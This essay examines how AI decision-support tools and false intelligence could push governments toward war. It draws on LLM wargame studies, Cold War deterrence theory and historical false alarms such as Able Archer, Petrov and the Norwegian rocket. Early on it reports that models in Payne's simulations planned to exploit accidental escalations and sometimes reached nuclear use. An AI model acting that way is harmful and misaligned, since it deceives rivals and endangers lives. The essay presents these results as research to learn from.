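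Companies replace models faster than researchers can test them. Claude 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the more restrained models in their tests, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached the nuclear level more often than either rival in Payne's games. This doesn't prove that Claude became more aggressive, since the game changed along with the model. But an armed force that switched versions could not have relied on the earlier results, and would have to repeat the same test on every new release. Jensen and colleagues plan to do this and keep most of their questions secret so that the answers do not end up in training data. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

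### The missing test of a false report

In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot got the cargo wrong, and people planned the boarding. To test whether a model would make such an error worse, researchers would have to compare its advice in the same crisis with and without a false report. Rivera, Jensen, Lamparth, Payne, Elbaum and their co-authors did not make this comparison, but some of their results come close to it.

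In one of Payne's scenarios, intelligence agencies report "with high confidence" that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike, and the briefing adds that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Both sides apparently receive this text before either has made a move, so the warning isn't based on anything the opponent has done. Gemini had started a full nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. But in another, Claude wrote on the fourth turn that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. Without a version of the scenario that omits the warning, it is impossible to tell how much of the escalation the warning caused.

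The simulated accidents also produced misleading signals. In 86 percent of games, at least one action was more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side that made the move knew it was unintended. That side could have explained the accident publicly, but in several examples that Payne quotes, the model planned to exploit the accident because the opponent might now think the model was reckless.

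Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. This made no significant difference to the recommendations of the experts or of any of the three models. If people and models ignored the reliability of an intelligence report in the same way, a confidence score on the freighter would do little good. But the study tested statements about a weapon rather than an intelligence report, and with about 24 human teams in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

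The available actions also matter. The sensible response to a doubtful report is often to check it, but none of Payne's 30 options allows a leader to do only that. The closest is "Limited Military Probing", which combines reconnaissance flights with border incursions. The Taiwan game did include gathering intelligence as an option, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose it more often than GPT-3.5 did.

A better experiment could use the freighter. One version of the prompt would contain only the manifest, which lists forty crates of pumps. A second would add a report that the ship "may be carrying" parts for a nuclear program, and a third would state this as fact. The model's options would include requesting the original documents and waiting a day. Suppose it recommended boarding in 5 percent of runs with the manifest alone, 60 percent with the hedged report and 65 percent with the flat one. The word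 "may" would then have almost no effect on its advice, which would also fail to reflect the contradiction between the report and the manifest. Researchers could easily add such variants to an existing set of questions and rerun them whenever a new model appears.

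## How a false belief can lead to war

A false report can lead a navy to board a ship, but a war starts only if the other government fights back. Whether it does depends largely on what each side believes about the other. Political scientists and economists have studied how such beliefs form, how they reinforce each other and when a government acts on them. Much of this work dates from the Cold War, when they most feared a mistaken nuclear strike, but the reasoning also applies to a dispute over a freighter. Many historians object that wars almost never begin by mistake.

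### Misperception and the spiral of fear

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis listed ways leaders misread other states. They tend to fit new information into what they already believe, to see other governments as more hostile and better coordinated than they are, and to assume their own peaceful intentions are clear to others. Jervis did not think it foolish to fit facts to existing beliefs, since nobody can interpret an ambiguous report without them. But a cabinet that suspects its rival of arming an ally will readily believe a report of missile parts on the freighter, while a cabinet that trusts the rival will look for an error.

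In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis (1976) described how two frightened states can make each other feel less safe. One state arms to feel safer, but this alarms its neighbours, who assume the worst and arm too. The result is a spiral of insecurity that nobody intended. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. It can trap even states that want no more than they have because, as Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, there is no authority above them.

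A false positive can start such a spiral, which then seems to confirm it. Suppose the navy believes that the freighter's owner is smuggling missile parts and doubles its patrols. The owner's government sends warships to protect its trade. The navy's analysts doubt that anyone would send warships to escort pumps, so they become surer of the original report. A classifier that labels the warships as escorts is right, but their presence is not evidence of what the freighter is carrying.

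In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never said what a spiral consists of. He defines it broadly, as any conflict that grows through positive feedback. In a spiral that comes from the security dilemma, he writes, a state takes its protective measures deliberately and knowingly. Better information about the rival's fears would therefore not always stop the state, because it may know that its measures frighten the rival and still think them necessary.

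Governments can also be too trusting. Jervis contrasted the spiral with cases in which a state underestimates an aggressor and invites an attack by seeming weak, as Britain and France arguably did in the 1930s. A concession calms a frightened rival but encourages an aggressive one, and the government has to decide whether to make one before it knows which kind of rival it faces.

### The point at which a state acts

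A government that fears an attack can make two mistakes. If it strikes and no attack was coming, it has started an unnecessary war, at a cost F. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers damage M that striking first would have prevented. Let p be its belief that an attack is coming. The expected cost of striking is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Striking looks better when

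p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

With F = 50 and M = 100, the threshold is one third. A government with these values would strike even if it thought peace was almost twice as likely as an attack. If it protected its forces well enough to reduce M to 10, the threshold would rise to 83 percent. If an enemy's first strike could destroy nearly everything it had, raising M to 450, the threshold would fall to 10 percent. Schelling (1960) expresses the same criterion as odds in *The Strategy of Conflict*: a player attacks when p / (1 − p) exceeds the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

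The effect of a false alarm depends on what the government believed beforehand. The cargo classifier's flag multiplied the odds by 95. A warning that strong would raise a government's belief from about 0.5 percent to about one third, but from one in a million to only about one in 10,500. An alarm that officers would dismiss in a quiet year could therefore be dangerous in a crisis, even with the same sensor and software.

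Real governments have more than two options, and each option has its own threshold. Putting air defences on alert may mean a loss of only 1 if the fear is groundless, so with M = 100 it makes sense once belief reaches about 1 percent. Governments therefore take small precautions on weak evidence, and their rivals can see the precautions without knowing how weak the evidence is.

### Schelling's burglar

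The American economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fear of attack could multiply even between two people who reason correctly. He first analysed the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. In the book version, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on, and either may fire in self-defence.

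To find out whether this reasoning really leads to shooting, Schelling gave each outcome a value. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Both players prefer peace. He then assumed that each might attack anyway, through irrationality or error, with a probability known to both. For player A, the values are as follows:

| Chance that A attacks anyway | Chance that B attacks anyway | Value to A if both choose peace | Value to A of attacking first | Result |
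|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both choose peace |
| 20% | 80% | −0.14 | 0.10 | A attacks, so B does too |
| 80% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack |

Here, worrying about what the burglar thinks the householder thinks does not give either player more reason to attack. If the basic risk is large enough to make one player attack, both do; otherwise, both can see that it is too small. In this example the limit is 50 percent. F / (F + M) gives the same figure, since a wrong attack loses 1 − 0.5 and a wrong wait loses 0 − (−0.5), each equal to 0.5.

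Fear does multiply if it changes how likely a player is to attack. Nervous people may fire without deciding to, and in a government that votes, rising fear may win over one more minister at a time. Schelling's most relevant case is a warning system that makes errors. A government that grows more afraid tells its officers to act on weaker evidence so that they miss fewer real attacks, but this also produces more false alarms and makes an attack by mistake more likely. The rival notices and loosens its own criteria, so each government makes the other more dangerous even though both are behaving sensibly.

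The warning system's setting is equivalent to the cargo classifier's threshold, and in Schelling's model the rival's best setting depends on it. Both sides would be safer if both demanded stronger evidence. In the version where the two sides are equally likely to attack on purpose and must have identical systems, the best agreement is to have no warning systems at all. Few governments would sign such a treaty, because each would worry that the other had secretly kept a system.

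### An illustration with two frightened governments

A small model with invented numbers makes the feedback easier to follow. Let x be country A's fear, meaning the probability it gives to an attack by B, and let y be B's fear of A. Each has a fixed part of 0.05, for reasons such as old quarrels, and a part that grows with the other side's fear, which shows up as alerts and troop movements:

x = 0.05 + b × y and y = 0.05 + b × x

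The number b measures how strongly each side reacts to the other. While both fixed parts are equal, the solution is x = y = 0.05 / (1 − b). With b = 0.8, both fears settle at 0.25, below the one-third threshold.

Now a false alarm adds 0.05 to A's fixed part. Nothing has happened to B, but B sees A's reaction, A sees B's, and the fears climb in turns:

| Turn | A's fear | B's fear |
|---|---|---|
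| Before the alarm | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.332 |
| 4 | 0.366 | 0.342 |
| Eventually | 0.39 | 0.36 |

A passes one third on the third turn and B on the fourth, although the alarm alone raised A's fear only to 0.30. With b = 0.5, both sides start at 0.10, and the same alarm raises A only to about 0.17 and B to about 0.13. The general solution contains the factor 1 / (1 − b²), which is 1.3 for b = 0.5 and 2.8 for b = 0.8. As b approaches 1, the factor grows without limit, and the model stops making sense because a probability cannot exceed 1.

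The time it takes to correct the error matters as much as its size. If A learns after the second turn that the alarm was false, its fear drops to about 0.30 on the next turn, and both sides drift back towards 0.25. If A learns this only after the fourth turn, either side may already have attacked.

The model belongs to a tradition that goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who wrote equations for arms races. Its obvious weakness is that nobody has measured b for any pair of governments. The value need not even be positive, since a leader who sees that the other side is frightened may pull back, as leaders often have in serious crises.

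### Why governments do not simply ask

If the navy doubts the report on the freighter, it could call the government that owns the cargo. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why the answer might be useless. Fearon starts from the premise that war is destructive, so there should always be some peaceful deal that both sides prefer. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning it all, fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

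False beliefs can eliminate these deals. If A thinks it will win with probability p, and B thinks it will win with probability r, A will demand at least 100p − 20 dollars and B at least 100r − 20. The $100 can cover both demands only if p + r is at most 1.4. If both sides are certain of victory, each demands at least $80. Smaller errors can also prevent a deal. If overly optimistic intelligence leads each side to believe it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each demands at least $55, for a total of at least $110.

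Geoffrey Blainey, an Australian historian, argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon replies that they can agree on that and still fight, because one may misjudge how much the other is willing to suffer. He argues that lack of information cannot fully explain war in either case, since both sides would gain by sharing what they know. They don't share it because they also want a good deal. A state that would never fight has as much reason to sound determined as one that would, so each side discounts what the other says.

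He illustrates this with the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the state secretary, Jagow, had written three days earlier that there would certainly be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor meanwhile concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for anyone to back down.

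A government can make its words believable by doing something a bluffer would hesitate to do, such as mobilising troops, but the mobilisation itself creates a risk of war. This explains some behaviour that looks reckless in a crisis. It is also a problem for software that estimates hostile intent, because a state that mobilises to be believed, and so avoid a war, may look much like one that mobilises to start a war.

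The freighter's owner will say that the crates hold pumps whether or not they do, so the navy has little reason to believe the denial. The navy also has to keep the intercepted call secret, so the owner never learns that the suspicion rests on a conversation about a different shipment and cannot point out the mistake. A false intelligence report that is kept secret therefore has the same effect as private information in Fearon's theory.

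Fearon also examines what happens when attacking first gives an advantage. If striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, 40 percentage points in this example, no peaceful split is stable. A smaller advantage narrows the range of stable splits. If each side would win 60 percent of the time by attacking and 40 percent by defending, the range shrinks from $30–70 to $40–60. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough to rule out every peaceful split. He finds that even in July 1914, leaders did not argue that they had to attack regardless of how the quarrel was settled. He thinks the fear of a first strike is more likely to aggravate other causes of war.

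### Escalation during a conventional war

Posen (1982) warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* that a large conventional war, once begun, could push the superpowers' leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted to make. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) describes this pressure as something that naturally accompanies fighting on land, at sea and in the air, rather than a mindless accident or a preference for nuclear war.

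An air force has good reason, for instance, to destroy radars that track its aircraft, but the same radars may also warn the defender of nuclear missiles. As it loses them, the defender knows less about what is coming and has more reason to think that its nuclear forces are the next target. This raises M and lowers the threshold, so the defender needs less evidence to act while the quality of its evidence is falling.

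*Pathways to Disaster* (2023), a study by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, applies this idea to NATO and Russia during the war in Ukraine. Two of the mechanisms it describes are directly relevant to decision support. The first is uncertainty caused by too little or too much information, since Russia's command, communication and intelligence systems are deteriorating and under attack. The second is the mixing of conventional and nuclear systems, where a labeling mistake like the one in Minab could do great harm. If a database lists a site as an ordinary radar when it also serves the nuclear forces, planners may strike it without realizing that the other side could interpret this as an attack on those forces.

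### What automation may change

Software can change how much time is available, how many alarms there are, how visible military preparations are, and how two warning systems affect each other. There is no public evidence of how large these effects are in a real crisis.

In the model of mutual fear, the effect of a false alarm depends on how many turns pass before it is disproved. Suppose each turn takes a day and disproving the alarm takes two days. A's fear then peaks at 0.332, just under the threshold. If software cuts a turn to an hour but disproving the alarm still takes two days, 48 turns pass and the two sides' fears reach 0.39 and 0.36. If software also cuts the check to two hours, only two turns pass, as before, and the faster pace does no harm.

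More automated analysis can also mean more false alarms. Suppose that on each day of a 30-day crisis there is a one in 1,000 chance that a serious false alarm gets past every check. The chance of at least one during the crisis is then 3 percent. If an agency produces ten times as many alarms and its checks do not improve, the daily chance rises to one in 100 and the chance for the crisis to 26 percent. People may well learn to ignore a system that raises so many false alarms, which would make them less likely to act on any alarm, including a real one.

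Satellites and classifiers can find preparations that a rival would once have missed. This can raise b, because each side reacts to more of what the other does. The effect depends largely on whether the software can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and the images often don't contain enough evidence to do so. A crew that drives a missile launcher out of its garage may be about to fire it or may be hiding it from an expected strike.

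When both sides automate, their systems can react to each other. An article in The New York Review of Books, published while the Soviet Union still existed, described how a sudden burst of Soviet radio traffic would reach the American warning system almost at once, and how the two sides' systems might interact in unforeseen ways to produce a "mutually reinforcing alert". Testing one system alone would not reveal this danger. Schelling's condition for a stable balance is that the product of the two sides' reaction strengths stays below 1. A system with a strength of 0.9 is stable opposite a rival with 0.5 (a product of 0.45) but not opposite one with 1.2 (a product of 1.08). A government therefore cannot fully judge the safety of its own system without knowing how the rival's system responds, which the rival keeps secret.

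### When better information calms a crisis

Advocates of military AI can reasonably argue that better information helps prevent war, and several of the same theorists support this view. Fearon argues that if both sides shared what they knew, they would find the deals that both prefer to war. Schelling compares two hostile states to business partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their joint vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because only then can they do business. Similarly, a state can gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

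A good warning system makes a surprise attack less rewarding. In Schelling's example, each side chooses peace as long as it estimates the other's chance of attacking at below 50 percent. If only half of all surprise attacks succeeded, that limit would rise to 75 percent. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus*, therefore treats cooperating with an enemy to guard against surprise attack as sound military policy.

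Reliable software could give leaders a reason to wait, for example by confirming every day that the other side's launchers are still in their garages. This works best when both sides can monitor each other well. If only one side gets much better sensors, it may use them to locate the other's missiles, which would give the weaker side more reason to fear a first strike.

The people who receive information also have to believe it. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence at Columbia University, concluded that major failures of warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts who overlook relevant data. Betts argued in 1978 that the usual remedies create new problems. Worst-case analysis, for example, makes a government less likely to be surprised by an attack, but if the government always assumes the worst, it will predict attacks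 that are not coming. In a later book, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, he wrote that even the best intelligence systems "will have big failures".

*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes the paradox that this work left unresolved. Accurate signals are always in the system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. AI is unlikely to resolve the paradox by finding the signals, because they are obvious only afterwards, when everyone knows which of the thousands of reports were true. Software tuned to find more true signals would also raise more false alarms, as the cargo classifier does at a lower threshold.

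### Do wars start by accident?

All of this assumes that a mistake can start a war, which many scholars deny. Lindley (2001), in *APSA Remarks on "Is War Rational?"*, writes that the study of war is fundamentally split over whether wars result from deliberate policy or from miscalculation, misperception and accident.

"No wars are unintended or 'accidental'," Blainey wrote, according to The Sydney Institute's review *The Paradoxes of War*, though leaders often don't intend the war to be as long and bloody as it becomes. The review applies this to 1914, the usual example of an accidental war. It argues that the leaders knew what they were doing but thought the outcome would depend on skill when it depended on chance. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, agrees that modern research traces that war to deliberate choices. He objects that theories of deterrence, bargaining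 and spirals still rely on the idea of accidental war.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg rejected the claim that military timetables took control away from politicians in 1914. According to a summary by the academic review forum H-Diplo/ISSF, he also found that German, Russian and French leaders were all thinking in terms of preventive war, a war fought now to avoid a worse one later. If so, false alarms in the last week of July did not create their willingness to fight.

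According to the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars in a century that were preemptive, meaning that a state attacked because it expected an attack at any moment. They were the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) adds that leaders often hold back when they see a conflict escalating, as the Americans did when Soviet troops shot down one of their spy planes over Cuba in 1962.

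Believing in accidental war may even be harmful. In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) worry that fear of an incident will make the United States and Taiwan look weak and tempt China to attack. A state that backs away from every confrontation can indeed cause a war. But their argument is about deterrence, and it gives no reason to board a ship on false intelligence, since a navy can check a report first without looking weak.

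The University of Maryland School of Public Policy warns that the operations armed forces use to guard against attack could lead to an accidental war. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* argues that misleading information can turn a collision at sea, or a provocation by a third country, into a war. Both sources describe what could happen, and there are few clear historical examples.

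Much of the disagreement is about words. The sceptics are right that large wars start only when someone decides to fight, but the people who decide may be acting on a false belief. Blainey himself wrote that in one sense "every war comes from a misunderstanding", a line that a review for the Hoover Institution quotes. The American bombing of North Vietnam in August 1964, for example, was deliberate but rested on a false report. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, likewise focuses on how accidents affect decisions, which is why it helps to have forces that need not be launched immediately.

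A false alarm might be a cause of war or only its trigger. A cause, such as a long rivalry, makes war likely over a period of years, while a trigger determines when it starts. If war would soon have come anyway, removing the trigger achieves little. Scholars have not settled whether this was so even for the First World War. In a collection edited by Goertz and Levy (2005), *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, one chapter examines contingency and catalysts in the war's origins, and another treats the war as unavoidable.

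A trigger for war matters less when another is likely to follow soon. Suppose two states remain so hostile for ten years that any serious incident would start a war. If such incidents are 90 percent likely each year, preventing one false alarm probably delays the war by about a year. If they are 2 percent likely each year, there is an 82 percent chance that the ten years will pass without one, so preventing a single false alarm most likely prevents the war. Automated errors would therefore matter most between tense rivals that seldom have serious incidents.

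Chance may play a large part in whether a crisis leads to war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two crises can look alike beforehand and end differently, and explaining why one of them led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view, a false report may well tip a particular crisis into war, even though nobody could base a general theory of war on false reports.

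Reiter found few cases of frightened states attacking first, which is strong evidence that they do not do so routinely, but his cases come from a century in which people did most of the analysis. According to the Carnegie Council, such attacks are rare because states seldom know whether an enemy is preparing to attack or to defend itself, and so they hesitate. A decision-support system could weaken that hesitation by presenting a wrong answer with high confidence, but would not do so if it showed how uncertain the answer was. The evidence that false beliefs lead to war is also incomplete. Scholars prefer to study wars, so they know little about how accurate governments' beliefs are in peacetime, according to notes on Jervis's later work at adambrown.info. Governments may have held many false beliefs that did not lead to war.

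CNN's most quoted remark about the Chinese ship in 2026, that the report "almost started a war", seems too strong given the distinction between a cause and a trigger. The false report nearly led to a boarding. For a war to follow, China would have had to decide to answer with force instead of a protest, and the United States would have had to decide to respond in turn. Someone would have had time to check the cargo before each decision. But by then American sailors would have been on board a Chinese ship, and China's leaders could not easily have known that the boarding was a mistake.

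## False alarms and false reports in past crises

The KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer model called VRYAN to try to judge when the United States might attack. The model, whose name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", is the closest historical precedent for software that estimates a rival's intentions. Most public knowledge of it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released a censored version in 2015.

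### The KGB's model and its inputs

The KGB developed the VRYAN model in the mid-1970s and was using it by the end of the decade. Its database reportedly held about 40,000 weighted elements on military, economic and political strength. Soviet analysts chose these elements because they thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data. The model set American strength at 100 and expressed Soviet strength as a share of it. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 but preferred 70. If the figure dropped below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 it had fallen to 45.

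The analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, but the model did not measure whether it was preparing to do so. The inputs included the Soviet state budget, labour pool and currency reserves, so a bad year for the Soviet economy could bring the model closer to a warning even if US behaviour had not changed. The score of 45 may have been a fair estimate of Soviet weakness, but it became a warning only through the analysts' assumption, which no amount of data in the model could test.

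The Board suspected that the Soviet leaders trusted the model because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. According to one passage, whose source is redacted, the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of its score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, had made any plans based on the score.

The KGB also had its officers abroad look for direct signs of an attack. Its chief, Yuri Andropov, who became the Soviet leader in 1982, told a KGB conference in 1981 that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. According to the historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the signs on the KGB's lists included full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving balls and dinners, museums moving their treasures, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. The final list, from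 1986, had 292 indicators. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of appearing for an innocent reason in any two weeks, about three would appear in that time on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 95 percent (1 − 0.99^292).

From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. The Board found that none of the political officers who worked on these reports in London believed an attack was near, but they forwarded whatever they could find. In March 1984 the London office took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB cables customarily left out the specific source, so Moscow could not tell that the story came from the British press. Headquarters praised another report, about a local campaign for blood donors,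 as especially interesting. The Board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' worries produced more reports, which worried them further.

Some inputs were wrong. Warsaw Pact sources reported that the new American Pershing II missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany, when its range was 1,800. The FBI also told the Board that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had passed the Soviets material that they could have read as evidence of plans for a first strike.

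### Able Archer and the war scare of 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Soviet planners had long expected a real attack to begin under cover of an exercise. The Board wrote that Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions that autumn, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

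Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response. The exercise ended on schedule and the Soviet forces stood down. The Board thought American officers had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might really be afraid.

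When the study became public, the National Security Archive (2015), a Washington research group that had fought for 12 years to get it released, said it showed that the war scare was real. The Board was more careful. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had worried the Soviets, but found it hard to judge how worried they were, and it noted that US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

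Miles argues that even this goes too far. He found in archives from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and other former Warsaw Pact countries that the computer project was still in research and development in November 1983. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The Czechoslovak military's report on the exercise was barely over a page long, and a Stasi spy inside NATO reported no sign of preparations for war. At its next two meetings, the Politburo mostly discussed domestic matters. Miles also traces the story of the near-war to one person, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. Four books that seem to confirm one another all rest on his recollections, and nobody has found the telegram he described.

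Miles and the Board may be using one name for two different things. The Board's model scored the balance of power and reportedly sent results to the Politburo every month, while Miles's unfinished project was meant to process signs of an attack. His findings therefore make it unlikely that anyone received a computer warning of an imminent NATO strike in November 1983, but they do not rule out that leaders were receiving unfavorable scores. The best examples of the reporting cycle come from March 1984, too late to explain the reaction to Able Archer, although some London officers already suspected in 1983 that their own alarming reports were partly to blame for Moscow's fears.

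Neither side has a complete record. The KGB's archives are closed, the retired Soviet officers whom Miles quotes had reasons to deny that they had panicked, and Moscow did not tell its allies everything. Accounts even disagree about when the Soviet alert ended. Miles gives 9 November, the day the exercise turned to nuclear use, and the Board gives 11 November. It would be odd for generals who feared an attack to end the alert on the earlier date. On balance, the evidence supports a real Soviet fear of American intentions and a precautionary alert in some units, but not the popular claim that Able Archer almost started a nuclear war.

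American intelligence may meanwhile have made the opposite mistake. In 1984, two formal estimates dismissed the idea that Soviet leaders saw a real danger of war and treated their statements as propaganda. The Board objected more to the estimates' certainty than to their conclusion. It wanted analysts to list several explanations and estimate how likely each was and how much damage would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Even if there had been only a 20 percent chance that the fear was genuine, the risk would have justified making the next exercise look less threatening. According to documents that the National Security Archive (2013) posted, President Reagan concluded that the Soviets might be "scared of us & think we are a threat" and wanted to discuss it with them in person.

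### The exercise tape of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive's count. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that most false warnings looked odd in some way, but this one had every feature of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The warning also appeared at several command posts at once, which seemed to rule out a local fault.

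In fact, someone had loaded a training scenario into a live NORAD computer. All the command posts were receiving its output, so their agreement was no evidence of an attack. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellite and radar data directly, found that the sensors had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. A few days later, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of such errors.

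The alarm came during the working morning, so a well-known story about that day is probably wrong in part. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles. UPI (2019) also puts the alarm at 3 a.m. The aide, William Odom, wrote on 3 June 1980 that he had monitored a warning call "last night", so Brzezinski may have remembered two incidents as one.

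The alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to recognise as false because the reported number of incoming missiles changed from 2 to 0 and then to 200, according to *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980* on The Black Vault, a website that publishes government files. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

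The fault came back three days later. A memorandum in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. Officers had learned to doubt this pattern and stopped the process before it reached a formal threat conference, but the rest of the alert procedure had already begun, and some bomber crews had started their engines.

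Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that another false alert was possible, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A Senate report that October counted 147 false alarms in 18 months that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks, or about two a week. It concluded that the system as a whole had worked because people had recognised the machines' errors. Huessy, a commentator who defends land-based missiles, uses that report in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to reject the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. On the public record he is right about these cases, because nobody prepared an order to launch. The American alarms are much better documented than any of the Soviet or Russian ones.

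### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The error came at a bad time. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) points out that the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and that the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe.

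Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. His main reason was that an American first strike would have involved a barrage of missiles, not five, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, which had only recently entered service. Ground radars later showed nothing, but they could not have detected a missile until minutes after the satellite alarm, so he had to decide without them. Soviet investigators eventually blamed the alarm on sunlight reflected from clouds.

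Petrov's reasoning fits Bayes' rule, because a report of only five missiles was probably less likely in a real attack than in a malfunction. The same reasoning would have failed in the American case of 1979, when the false warning showed an attack as large as a real one was expected to be.

Petrov deserves credit, but it is an exaggeration to say, as people often do, that he alone prevented a nuclear war. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command. At least three higher headquarters would have assessed it, and only the country's leaders could order a launch. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so a warning alone would at most have led to a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. However, the Board reported that in some Soviet exercises, missiles left their silos before the simulated American warheads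 arrived. Nobody knows what the higher headquarters would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

Miles uses the case as evidence against the war scare, because the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement at once, although officers who expected an American attack should have been inclined to believe the alarm. This is reasonable evidence about the officers on duty that night, but weaker evidence about the political leaders, who did not have to make a decision. The account relies on Petrov's interviews and the memoirs of a Soviet general, Yuri Votintsev, without the original logs. The two men's versions differ in part, since Votintsev describes a "mass launch" and Petrov remembered five missiles.

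### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reports that officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station detected it. The rocket was unusually large and eventually climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military's European command. On radar, it could have been a missile from an American submarine. Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles would not have helped much, because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single warhead that exploded high in the atmosphere and blinded their radars.

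Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. As with the analyst's remark about the school in Minab, the correct information was in an office with no link to the people who needed it. EUCOM writes that Russian nuclear forces went on alert and that aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the case from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. The officers followed the rocket's path and within minutes saw that it was not heading for Russia.

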